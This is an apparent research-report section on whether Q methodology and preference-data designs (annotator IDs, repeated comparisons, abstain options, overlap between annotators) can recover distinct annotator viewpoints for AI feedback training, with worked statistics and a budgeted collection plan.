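Q researchers look for varied participants, and they defend this by distinguishing what Thomas and Baas call generalizing *about* a topic from generalizing *to* a population. Thomas and Baas point to American polls on abortion that used identical sampling, yet found ratios of pro-choice to pro-life adults ranging from 2:1 to 1:1 depending on the wording. A large random sample doesn't help much if the researchers haven't understood what views people hold.

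That is a good reason to run a Q study before a survey, but it can't replace the survey. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 22 of the 35 sorts defined the first factor, 8 the second and 5 the third. The researchers recruited through personal networks, so the first factor's 63% share partly reflects whom they knew. A developer who used these counts to weight three reward models, one for each factor, would build that recruitment bias into the weights.

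### The assumed repeat correlation

The 0.8 in the usual reliability formula is a guess at the repeat correlation, $r$, between two sorts by the same person. The general formula is

$$R = \frac{pr}{1 + (p-1)r}$$

The formula treats each of the $p$ defining sorts as a shared pattern plus independent error. The pattern makes up a share $r$ of the variation and the error makes up the rest. Averaging the sorts keeps the pattern but reduces the variation from error to $(1-r)/p$, and $R$ is the pattern's share of the remaining variation.

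With five defining sorts, a repeat correlation of 0.8 gives a factor reliability of 0.95, and one of 0.5 gives 0.83. This drop in reliability nearly doubles how far a statement's z-scores must differ to distinguish two such factors, from 0.60 to 1.13. A researcher who wrongly assumes a repeat correlation of 0.8 will report many differences that could easily be noise.

The formula also treats five people on a factor as if they were one person sorting five times, but people who share a viewpoint still differ from one another. If two people each load 0.5 on a factor and have nothing else in common, their sorts will correlate at about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Putting 0.25 into the formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for five people. This is a better guide to how closely the factor would match one computed from five other people with the same viewpoint.

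### People who sorted twice

The direct evidence on repeat correlations is favorable but limited. *Reliability and Validity of Q-Method Results* (Fairweather, 1981) cites a 1974 study in which people repeated their sorts after one and two weeks, with correlations above 0.95, though some may have remembered where they had put the cards. It also cites a case in which one person sorted 90 items again after eleven months, with a correlation of 0.81. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore a reasonable guess for people with settled opinions, but it may not apply to annotators who have never thought about how a chatbot should answer.

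In Fairweather's own test, seven landowners from a study of private forests in Missouri sorted a revised set of statements one to two years later. Five of them again loaded most highly on their original factor, which would happen about 5% of the time if they were assigned to the three factors at random. One of those five was nearly tied between two factors, with loadings of 0.53 and 0.52. The landowner who had fitted their original factor best, with a loading of 0.83, now loaded 0.42 on it and 0.56 on another.

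This is a modest result, given that Fairweather chose these seven because they had loaded highly the first time and seemed least likely to change. Rewording 17 of the 60 statements may have lowered the match. But the results suggest a factor can be more stable than the group of people who load on it. A developer who assigns annotators to viewpoints once and keeps the assignment for years will probably misplace some of them.

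Careless sorting can also badly distort results, particularly online. *Participant Engagement and Data Reliability with Internet-Based Q Methodology* added randomly generated sorts to a study to imitate low-quality data. Even a few seriously affected the loadings and changed which people loaded on the less dominant factors. Paid annotators working quickly could have the same effect. Asking some of them to repeat the sort a few weeks later would reveal part of the problem and replace the assumed reliability of 0.8 with a measured value.

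### Studies with new participants or statements

Brown points out in *On Validity and Replicability* that Stephenson left Q researchers few guidelines on validity and replication. According to Thomas and Baas, Stephenson thought that science should sometimes be judged by the new understanding it produces instead of by its predictions. A developer still needs prediction, because a viewpoint is useful for training only if it predicts what other people who hold it will choose.

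The easiest test for Q results to pass is whether similar factors appear when one group of participants is split up. Brouwer (1992), in *Validity*, split the people in one dataset into three equivalent groups, analyzed each separately, and found strikingly similar factors, so the results didn't depend on a few individuals. But all three groups sorted the same items, so the comparison can't show whether a different set of items would produce the same factors.

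Fairweather compared two full studies of Missouri forest owners, done at least a year apart by different researchers with different participants. Each study included more than 60 people and found three types of owner. Fairweather matched the types by reading their descriptions and adding up the scores of statements about each management objective. Two of the three types matched well. In both studies, for example, owners of one type cared most about preserving forests and opposed grazing.

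The remaining type is less convincing. Its written descriptions both emphasize cattle and wildlife, but the scores point the other way:

| Objective | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Timber production | 13 | 32 |
| Wildlife and recreation | 15 | 20 |
| Grazing | 15 | 19 |
| Preservation | 17 | 7 |

The order in the second study is the reverse of the order in the first, apart from a tie in the middle. Fairweather described the two orders as differing a little. The scores in the first study are so close together that their order may mean nothing, but then they can't be evidence that the two studies match either. Karen Dennis (1992) also objected to the comparison, because it forces the statements back into categories that the researcher invented and the participants never saw.

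Both samples also came from the same 14 counties, and Fairweather's team found participants through referrals. Finding similar types twice suggests that small, nonrandom samples can capture the main viewpoints in a community, but it doesn't show that such samples reach people outside the referral networks.

Thomas and Baas ran a stricter test in their studies of opinions about Bush. They worked separately and deliberately didn't share their procedures. One had 47 people sort 60 statements, and the other had 40 people sort a different set of 50. Both found three factors. The first separated Bush's admirers from his critics. People on the second doubted his sincerity, and people on the third praised his foreign policy and excused his domestic record.

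The researchers judged the match by reading, and argued that no single coefficient could measure it. But one statement, which describes Bush as capable in foreign policy and disengaged at home, appears in both sets in almost the same words. On a scale from −5 to +5, its scores on the three factors were +1, −1 and −4 in one study and −2, +5 and +1 in the other. One statement isn't enough to refute a match, and the others quoted for each factor do sound alike. Still, including a dozen identical statements in both sets would have allowed a numerical check.

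Two more studies, on abortion, also used separate statements and participants. Expositor (1987), in *Reliable Schematics*, reported identical factor structures and nearly identical interpretations. Together, the replications make it likely that Q studies can recover broad viewpoints on familiar public controversies, where people have often already heard the main positions. Preferences among chatbot answers, such as how long they should be, are less familiar and less publicly debated, so the same success is less certain there.

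When a factor fails to reappear, the cause can be hard to identify. Fairweather describes a study of opinions about the Vietnam War that found one hawkish and three dovish viewpoints in 1967, and only two of the dovish ones a year later. The researcher attributed the loss to a change in public opinion. The missing factor could also have been unreliable, and only repeat sorts from the same people could have distinguished the two explanations.

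### The dispute over whether Q is sound

The harshest recent criticism is *Overly ambitious*, by Kampen and Tamás (2014). After reviewing recommended practices and published studies, they concluded that Q methodology doesn't deliver the insight into subjectivity that it promises. They also argued that it doesn't adequately address threats to the claims it could legitimately make. In *Overly ambitious critics and the Medici Effect*, Brown, Danielson and van Exel (2014) replied on points including statement sampling, the forced grid, factor interpretation, researcher bias and the ratio of participants to statements. Kampen and Tamás responded in 2015. The two sides also disagreed about what subjectivity is, with Brown and colleagues holding that only the person sorting has direct access to their own point of view.

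A developer doesn't need to settle what subjectivity is, since factors that predict people's choices would be useful under either definition. The objection about sampling statements matters more in practice. There is no complete list of everything people might say about a topic, so nobody can show that a set of statements is representative. At most, a researcher can write a second set independently and see whether similar factors appear, as Thomas and Baas did.

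The evidence on the ratio of participants to statements supports Q's defenders. Calculating correlations or principal components does not require fewer participants than statements, although some Q researchers do. In one Reagan study, Thomas and Baas had 75 people sort 56 statements and found the same two viewpoints as with 47 people and 60 statements.

Researcher bias is harder to dismiss, because the people who judged whether the factors matched in the forest and presidential studies had also worked on the studies and knew both sets of results. It would be better to give outsiders the unlabeled rankings from both studies and ask them to pair the factors. With three factors per study, a judge who guessed would pair them all correctly one time in six, so the test would need several judges.

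### General values and values in one domain

Viewpoints found with broad statements may not carry over to a particular use. In *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?*, Obie, Shahin and colleagues (2021) had eight health app users sort two sets of ten statements. The first set came from a standard values questionnaire, with one statement for each of ten values, such as security or tradition. The team wrote the second set from reviews of health apps, again with one statement per value. The statement for achievement, for example, was a parent's complaint about spending most of a day trying to print a child's immunization record.

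The team kept three factors from the general sort and two from the health sort. In the general sort, one viewpoint put enjoyment and independence first, another security, and the third helping others. All three also valued success. In the health sort, one group cared most about safety and the other about getting things done. Only security and success appeared in the labels for both sorts.

This fits the idea that people apply different priorities in different settings, but the evidence is weak. The general factors accounted for 44%, 18% and 11% of the variation. With eight participants, each person's sort contributes 12.5%, so the third factor explains less variation than a single sort contributes. The team's cutoff was low enough to keep that factor, but a slightly stricter one would have left two factors in both sorts. With ten statements, a loading also has to exceed 0.62 to pass even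 the looser significance test.

Changing the statements raises another problem, because the general statements are first-person descriptions and the health statements are complaints about products. Someone might rank the complaint about the immunization record highly because it is vivid, or because they have children, without caring much about achievement. Comparing pairs of people would show more clearly whether general values carry over. If they did, then among the 28 pairs that eight people form, those with similar general sorts would also tend to have similar health sorts. A developer could run the same check on sorts of responses to different prompts.

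### A Q study of people and language models

Zheng and colleagues ran the closest thing to a Q study for AI training, although they aimed to evaluate models. Their 35 participants lived in 22 countries, and 31 of them were under 35. Only six listed English, the language of the statements, as a native language. The median participant took 44 minutes to place 140 statements and write 16 explanations, or less than 20 seconds per statement.

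The team called the second and third factors "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". The three factors have 22, 8 and 5 defining sorts, which add up to all 35 participants. But the team's plot of the loadings shows some people loading significantly on more than one factor. The researchers appear to have assigned each person to the factor with their highest loading instead of leaving out the mixed sorts. This makes the three viewpoints seem to describe the whole group.

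To test stability, the team removed one participant at a time, repeated the analysis, and correlated the new factor scores with the originals. For the three factors, the average correlations were 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950, and the lowest were 0.974, 0.910 and 0.751. Removing one person could therefore change the smallest factor considerably.

High averages are less impressive than they look, because each pair of analyses shares 34 of its 35 sorts. If a researcher averages $n$ random sorts and then removes one, the new average will correlate with the old one at about

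$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

For groups of 22, 8 and 5, this gives 0.98, 0.94 and 0.89. Removing someone from outside the group wouldn't change its average. The full analysis can also move people between factors, so random data would probably give lower correlations than these, but overlap alone can produce correlations of this size. The test shows that no single person created the first two factors, but it isn't a replication, which would require new participants. The team also didn't ask the original participants to sort a second time.

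The researchers then had 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families rank the same statements. They ran each model ten times at each of two randomness settings, which produced 240 sorts. In the human data, each statement has a score on each of the three factors, which places it in a three-dimensional space. For each model and setting, the team built a similar space from how the rankings varied across the ten runs.

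One measure was the correlation between the two sets of coordinates after rotating the model's space to fit the human one as closely as possible. Its highest value was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. The other was the correlation between the distances separating statements in the model's space and the same distances in the human one, and it reached at most 0.18. In five of the 24 combinations of model and setting, the runs varied too little to calculate either measure.

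These low scores are hard to interpret because the human space reflects disagreements between people, while the model's space reflects random variation in one model's output. A model could have ordinary moral priorities and still score near zero. The team also made a simpler comparison, correlating each model's average ranking with the human factor it most resembled. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. Since the stricter cutoff for 140 statements is 0.22, at least half of the average rankings wouldn't count as belonging to any of the three viewpoints.

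The models' rankings also depended heavily on the prompt. When the team reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under each wording correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. This is a good reason not to substitute models for participants in a Q study, at least when they have to rank 140 statements at once.

### The study nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have run a Q study on preference annotators and then trained a model on the result. Of the 55 presentations listed in the program of the Q Conference (2026), 11 mention AI in their titles, but no title refers to people who judge model outputs. In one typical study, 31 online graduate students sorted 20 statements about AI in their coursework, and the analysis identified skeptics, enthusiasts and pragmatists. These groups differ in their opinions about using AI, but two enthusiasts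 may still disagree about which of two answers is better.

The evidence for Q methodology therefore comes from other subjects, and almost all of it concerns whether similar factors reappear, not whether people on the same factor make the same choices.

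## What feedback data must contain before viewpoints can be recovered

To group annotators by their labels, a developer needs data that links several labels to each person and includes different people's judgments of the same things. Even a dataset with millions of labels can lack both.

### What a second answer reveals

In the earlier example, two populations both choose answer A 58% of the time. Everyone in the uniform population leans weakly toward A, while the split population contains two opposed camps. If each person answered twice, their two answers would match 51% of the time in the uniform population and 82% of the time in the split one.

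Fifty people giving two labels each would be enough to tell the populations apart, because their match rates differ by 31 percentage points and the standard error on a match rate from 50 people is about 7 points. Without annotator IDs, a developer could not tell which of the 100 labels came from the same person.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this idea into a general result. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and consider the average answer a person would give if they could judge the same pair afresh many times. This average is 0.16 for everyone in the uniform population, and either 0.8 or −0.8 in the split one. Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of these averages across people. It satisfies

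$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two random people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. In the uniform population both rates are 49%, so $\tau$ is zero. In the split population they are 49% and 18%, so $\tau$ is 0.61.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent given the preference behind them, but people remember their earlier answers. If everyone in the uniform population repeated their first answer from memory, nobody would contradict themselves, and the data would look like two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Replacing the repeated question with an equivalent comparison, such as another choice between a short and a long answer to a similar prompt, reduces this problem, though people may then answer differently because the prompts differ.

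Persistent disagreement can also have causes other than values, because someone who always misreads the instructions in the same way adds to $\tau$ as much as someone with a considered view. People who share a viewpoint should side together across comparisons, and a high $\tau$ on one comparison doesn't show that they do. To check that, a developer has to correlate people's answers across comparisons, which again requires annotator IDs.

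### People who have no preference

Some annotators may not care which answer is better, but the interface requires them to choose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls this lack of a real preference a non-attitude, and points out that current practice is to record one choice under one condition and treat it as a direct measurement of preference.

Saravanan and colleagues calculate that if people without a preference choose at random, a 58% share for A is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 84% of responses coming from such people. At the upper end, 16% of people prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 84% choose at random, which gives A 16% + 42% = 58%.

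Repeated answers alone don't reveal how often people are indifferent. Suppose that on each occasion every person has a 16% chance of preferring A and otherwise flips a coin. Each person's repeated answers will match 51% of the time, exactly as in the uniform population. The developer can measure indifference only by letting people express it. The paper proves that repeated answers determine $\tau$, that an option to abstain determines the share of responses without a preference, and that a developer needs both kinds of data to learn both quantities. Random choice by indifferent people is also the most favorable assumption for ordinary data. If they tend to pick the first answer shown instead, even A's 58% share becomes misleading.

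In a simulation, the researchers created three kinds of comparison. In the first, disagreement is mostly noise, and the developer should average it out. In the second, people persistently disagree, and the developer should model them separately. In the third, many people have no preference, and the developer should ask a better question. A rule that used only anonymous labels did little better than guessing, even with 512 labels per comparison. With repeats alone or an abstain option alone, the rule still confused two of the kinds. With both, it reliably recognized all three, using at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with the abstain option.

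The simulated annotators satisfied the theory's assumptions, so the simulation tests the mathematics more than it provides evidence about people. It does suggest that the number of repeated pairs required by the paper's formal guarantee is far too high to use as a quota. For the same setting, the guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs to classify a single comparison with 95% confidence.

### Why three options can reveal more than two

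*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that anonymous comparisons encode only the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt. Whether a developer can identify separate groups from those probabilities depends on what else the developer assumes.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) models each person's reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length and warmth, and lets the weights vary across people in any way. The paper shows that the distribution of preferences is then not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited labels would not determine it. In its example, half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, so every comparison splits 50–50,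 just as it would if everyone chose at random.

Asking annotators to choose among three answers can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons hide. Suppose half the annotators give a long answer a score of 2, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, while the other half reverse these scores. Suppose also that each annotator picks an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. When annotators see two answers at a time, every pair splits evenly, as it would if they chose at random. When they see all three, 44% pick the long answer, 12% the medium and 44% the short, whereas random choice would give each a third. A choice from three options reveals more because it shows that the same person preferred the chosen answer to both of the others.

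Under some conditions, one choice per person from three answers is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. The answers' features must vary in every direction, including by very small amounts, extreme weights must be rare, and the answers people see must be unrelated to their preferences. The last condition can easily fail on platforms where people bring their own prompts. Even when the theorem applies, the developer learns only how common different preferences are, and with one choice per person still can't say with any confidence who belongs to which group.

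Giving users three options instead of two produced only a small practical gain in the paper's experiment. The experiment simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. With the third option, the accuracy of the best matching model rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed types and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the remaining type. Models trained on plentiful data with the types known reached 71% to 77%. A choice from three options also carries more information than a choice from two, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with identifiability.

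The paper's other solution is to collect many varied two-way comparisons from each person. A person's weights are identifiable if the comparisons vary along as many independent directions as there are features. If each person's weights must be estimated from their own comparisons alone, this is easy with five features but impractical with the thousands inside a neural reward model. Clustering needs fewer comparisons from each person because people in the same cluster share an estimate.

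InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking contained several comparisons by one person, which these results require. A developer who stores such rankings as separate, anonymous pairs loses the record of which comparisons came from the same person.

### When anonymous pairs are enough in theory

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that seems to contradict the 50–50 counterexample. The theorem covers populations made of two groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. If there are at least five items and the developer knows the overall preference probability for every pair, those probabilities almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes, even without annotator IDs.

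At least five items are needed because four give fewer equations than unknowns. With $n$ items, each of the two groups has $n-1$ free scores, because only differences between scores matter, and the groups' relative size is also unknown, which makes $2n-1$ unknowns. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs has one observed probability, which gives one equation. Four items therefore give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the researchers used algebraic geometry. They checked by computer that one particular case with five items has a unique solution, apart from swapping the two groups' names, and proved that this carries over to almost all other cases.

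The counterexample doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only "almost all" combinations of group sizes and scores. The counterexample requires groups of exactly equal size with opposite scores, which has zero probability if sizes and scores are chosen at random. The theorem also assumes exactly two groups, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues allow any number. By the same count, three groups would need at least seven items, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

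Cases close to the counterexample are still very hard in practice. For example, 60% of people might score five answers to one prompt one point higher at each step from shortest to longest, while the other 40% score them one point lower at each step. These preferences are strong, since members of the larger group choose the longest answer over the shortest 98% of the time. Yet a single Bradley–Terry model with weak preferences can match the overall share on all ten pairs to within about 2.6 percentage points. A developer would need roughly 1,400 labels on a pair before that gap was twice its standard error. With annotator IDs, the developer could ask 20 people to compare the longest and shortest answers twice. About 96% would repeat their choice if there were two groups, compared with 52% if everyone had the same preferences.

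The theorem's other requirement, a fixed set of items with every pair compared, doesn't fit most feedback data. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the items in RLHF are typically unique prompt-response pairs. If each prompt has only two responses, it supplies one observed probability but adds two unknowns, one for how strongly each group prefers the first response. Adding prompts therefore makes the shortage of equations worse. A reward function that applies across prompts could relate the unknowns to each other, but the 2022 theorem doesn't cover that case. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

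### Two coffee drinkers without names

Researchers have separated two annotators' preferences without annotator IDs in at least one toy problem. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two people comparing coffees at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, and the data don't record who made each choice. A standard model fitted to the pooled choices favored lukewarm coffee, which neither person enjoys. The researchers then fitted a mixture of two models, which recovered both people's preferences.

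This success depended on the researchers knowing there were two clusters, using the same choice rule that had generated the data, and having plenty of comparisons along a single dimension. These conditions resemble those in the 2022 theorem. The two people also made 40% and 60% of the choices, so the data didn't exactly match the 50–50 counterexample.

The same approach failed when the researchers tried it on a language model with two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. Language has far more possible items than a temperature scale, and 32,768 comparisons covered very few of them. The annotators may also have been too evenly opposed. They were equally common, and one chose short sentences over long ones about 100% of the time while the other did so about 5% of the time, so the pooled data favored short sentences only 53% of the time. Dumoulin and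 colleagues describe finding annotator clusters without supervision as an open problem and suggest recording annotator IDs where possible.

Shirali and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which someone from every user type labels every comparison. This makes it possible to learn the policy with the highest average reward directly from the labels, but the method they prove correct uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. If there were five types, each equally likely to prefer either response and independent of the others, all five would agree on only one comparison in 16. Training a separate reward model for each type would use every comparison. Both approaches require the developer to know people's types before assigning the work, so this design suits a later round of labeling, after the viewpoints have been found.

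### How many comparisons clustering takes

Annotator IDs make clustering possible, but each person also has to supply enough labels. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a simple case in which $n$ people form $r$ clusters of equal size, everyone compares random pairs from the same $m$ items, and people in a cluster have identical Bradley–Terry scores.

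One method first gives each item a score for each person, equal to the item's wins minus its losses in that person's comparisons. With 50 items there are 1,225 possible pairs, so two people who each judge 60 random pairs will share only about three. But each item appears 2.4 times on average in each person's comparisons, so the two people's scores will cover many of the same items. The method then groups people with similar scores and fits one Bradley–Terry model to each group. In simulations, this worked better than clustering the raw comparisons.

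The researchers prove that the method accurately recovers almost everyone's preferences if the number of comparisons per cluster is on the order of

$$r \,\max(m,n)\, \log m \,(\log n)^2$$

A cluster contains $n/r$ people, so the number of comparisons each person must make grows with the square of $r$, the number of clusters. Looking for six viewpoints instead of three takes about four times as many comparisons per person. Once there are more items than people, the comparisons per person also grow in proportion to the number of items, which is a strong reason to keep the shared set small.

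The formula is useful for such trends but not for deciding how many comparisons to collect. With 1,000 people, 1,000 items and three clusters, it gives about 3,000 comparisons per person. The exact condition for accurate clustering also includes a constant of 512, and it would not be met here even if everyone compared all 499,500 pairs. Real annotators would probably need far fewer comparisons than the proof requires, though they won't share identical scores.

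*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) addresses the related problem of ranking models by average preference, without identifying any clusters. Earlier research had shown that one comparison per person can be too few even for this, because averaging choices differs from averaging preferences. Aiyer and Shao show that the number of times each person must repeat a comparison on the same task grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. A simple method that averages each person's estimated preferences needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats.

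Collecting several judgments from each person is worthwhile even for a developer who plans to train one model on everyone's pooled feedback. But some of the largest datasets have few judgments per person. Aiyer and Shao note that an early 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

### Overlap between annotators

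Most chat data has no small set of items that everyone compares, so the simplest way to tell whether two annotators are alike is to look at the comparisons they have both judged. The number of these is their overlap. If each person judges a random $k$ of $M$ comparisons, the expected overlap is

$$h = \frac{k^2}{M}$$

If 1,000 annotators each judge 50 of 10,000 comparisons, two annotators are expected to share 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 comparisons. About 78% of pairs share none, and only about 0.2% share three or more, so there is no point in calculating correlations between annotators. Each comparison still gets five labels on average, which is plenty for a majority vote, so a dataset can have enough labels per comparison and still be useless for comparing people.

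How much overlap is enough depends on how often the viewpoints lead to different choices. Suppose there are two camps, and on a fraction $f$ of the comparisons they are as strongly opposed as in the 58% example. On those comparisons, two people from the same camp agree 82% of the time and two from different camps agree 18% of the time. On the rest, camp makes no difference. Overall, the two agreement rates then differ by $0.64f$. The standard error of an agreement rate over $h$ shared comparisons is at most $0.5/\sqrt{h}$, so for the gap to be three standard errors,

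$$h \approx \left(\frac{1.5}{0.64f}\right)^2 \approx \frac{5.5}{f^2}$$

If 30% of comparisons divide the camps, two people need to have judged about 60 of the same comparisons before we can tell whether they belong to the same camp, and about 550 if only 10% do. Clustering algorithms can manage with fewer because they combine evidence from many people. But the number needed grows with the inverse square of that percentage, so choosing comparisons that divide the camps is far more efficient than adding ordinary ones.

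If comparisons were assigned at random from a pool of 10,000, each person would have to judge about 775 for any two people to have about 60 in common. Giving everyone the same 60 comparisons produces that overlap with only 60 judgments per person.

### How existing datasets compare

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of several datasets after processing, so they may be smaller than the originals. The last three columns below are calculated from those sizes, and the overlap calculation assumes that people judged random items.

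| Dataset | Task | Items | People | Ratings | Ratings per person | Ratings per item | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion survey | 77 | 10,000 | 731,000 | 73 | 9,500 | 69 |
| DICES | Toxicity | 990 | 160 | 65,000 | 406 | 66 | 167 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 19,000 | 864 | 37,000 | 43 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | 31,000 | 4,500 | 199,000 | 44 | 6.4 | 0.06 |
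| PRISM | Chat preferences | 8,000 | 1,400 | 8,000 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

OpinionQA has answers for 95% of the possible combinations of person and question. DICES is 41% complete by the same measure, and two of its raters still share many items on average. But if its raters worked in batches, two people in the same batch could share hundreds of items while two in different batches shared none, so a developer should count the overlap for every pair of people instead of relying on an average.

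ValuePrism has six ratings per item, but only about one in 16 pairs of its raters would share an item. PRISM has as many comparisons as ratings, so no two people judged the same comparison.

PRISM is also the only dataset in the table that records preferences between chatbot answers. The datasets with enough overlap for direct comparison between people cover survey questions and toxicity, so a clustering method that does well on OpinionQA may find too little overlap in chat preferences to work. Sorensen and colleagues avoid the need for overlap by describing each rater's values in words and clustering the descriptions, but their method depends on a language model inferring those values correctly.

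The Community Alignment dataset has more labels per person than PRISM, with a median of 67 comparisons. That could be enough to group people by viewpoint if many of them judged the same prompts. If they had drawn prompts at random from a pool of more than about 4,500, two typical annotators would share fewer than one prompt on average.

### A collection design with a budget

A developer who is about to collect new labels can fix most of these problems cheaply. For example, 1,000 annotators with a budget of 100 judgments each would cost about $67,000, at two minutes per judgment and $20 an hour. The table splits the work between 300 people who help find the clusters and 700 whom the developer only needs to assign to them.

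| Part | People | Judgments each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common block | 300 | 60 | 18,000 |
| Repeated items | 300 | 12 | 3,600 |
| Short common block | 700 | 15 | 10,500 |
| New comparisons | 300 | 28 | 8,400 |
| New comparisons | 700 | 85 | 59,500 |

The first three rows take 32% of the budget, or about $21,000. The other 67,900 judgments can each cover a different comparison and go toward training as usual. Having all 1,000 people do the full common block and the repeats would take 72% of the budget.

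**The common block.** Everyone in the first group judges the same 60 comparisons, so every pair of people has an overlap of 60. By the formula above, at least 30% of these comparisons must divide the viewpoints. The developer could choose 40 comparisons on which the viewpoints from a Q study predict different choices, and 20 at random. If half the predictions are right, a third of the block will divide people. The random comparisons give unexpected viewpoints some chance to appear.

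For the block, annotators could also rank three answers to each of 20 prompts. This still yields 60 comparisons, with half as many answers to read, and keeps each person's choices linked. But the three comparisons from a ranking aren't independent, and 20 prompts cover fewer topics than 60.

Each person in the first group judges 12 of the 60 comparisons again in a later session, with the order of the answers reversed. Some of the repeats should be equivalent comparisons on new prompts, to limit the effect of memory. If the repeats are spread evenly, each comparison gets 60 second answers, and each match rate has a standard error of about 6 points. This is enough to distinguish 51% from 82%, but not to detect a small amount of persistent disagreement on a single comparison. The average across the block will be much more precise.

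Annotators can choose A, B or "both acceptable". Those who choose "both acceptable" then say which answer they would pick if they had to. This follow-up question discourages people from using the option to save effort, and it keeps the data usable for standard training. A developer can also train on the ties directly, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model by Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*. Annotators who find both answers bad, or who can't judge the subject, need a different option. As Saravanan and colleagues point out, a single "no preference" category can't distinguish these reasons.

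Each annotator needs a pseudonymous ID that stays the same across sessions. Storing the order in which the answers appeared, the version of the instructions and how the person was recruited also helps, because any of these can create clusters that have nothing to do with values. Developers should assign new comparisons to people at random. If doctors label all the medical prompts, the developer can't separate doctors' preferences from the preferences that medical prompts bring out in anyone.

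After clustering the first group, the developer picks the 15 comparisons that best separate the clusters and gives them to the other 700 people before they label anything else. Suppose there are two equally common clusters, and on each comparison one chooses a given answer 70% of the time and the other chooses it 30% of the time. Assigning each person to the cluster whose usual answer they chose more often is then correct about 95% of the time. More clusters or weaker differences would require more comparisons. The developer should pick the comparisons using half of the first group and test how accurately they place people in the other half.

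The same design can make viewpoints recoverable in an existing dataset if it has annotator IDs and the developer can still reach the annotators. Inviting 300 of them back for the common block and the repeats would take 21,600 judgments and cost about $14,000 at the same rates. The developer could then link each person's cluster to every label they had already given. Without IDs, the developer would learn the viewpoints of those 300 people but couldn't tell which of the old labels were theirs.

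## Separating stable values from unstable answers

Two annotators can choose different answers even when they share values. One of them may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, or may form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. They may interpret a word like "helpful" differently. Or they may each find both answers acceptable but have to pick one. The labels can look the same in all these cases, so a developer needs separate tests to distinguish them.

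### No opinion, or a new one each time

The term non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same policy question at different times, many of their answers were almost unrelated. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, explain. (The paper also goes by the title *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.)

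Researchers can test for a non-attitude with the repeated comparison already described, which shows the same answers in reverse order in a later session. It exposes random choices and a habit of picking the first answer shown, but it would not detect a habit of picking the longer answer.

The rating interface can also make answers more consistent. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), raters who had an anchor to judge against gave significantly more consistent ratings of readability and coherence.

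Other annotators do think about the question, but form their preference as they answer it. In a well-known experiment, people chose differently when a 90% survival rate was described as a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's explanation that people hold many relevant considerations and answer from the few that come to mind. An annotator judging a cautious medical answer might think one week of a relative who ignored a symptom, and the next week of a doctor who wouldn't give a straight answer.

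Asking the same question in different words tests for these constructed preferences. The two versions must be equivalent. For example, "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" make an invalid pair because the second adds a criterion.

The two tests, repeating a question exactly and rewording it, overlap. Someone with no opinion will also answer a reworded question inconsistently, and someone who constructs a preference on the spot may contradict themselves on an exact repeat. The clearest sign of a constructed preference is that an annotator answers exact repeats consistently but changes their answer when the wording changes. The difference matters because a better question can help people who construct their preferences, while Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight.

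### Different readings of "helpful"

One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so consistency checks such as repeats and order changes can't detect the difference, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. This is especially troublesome for clustering, because people who share a reading will give stable and similar labels, just as people who share a viewpoint would.

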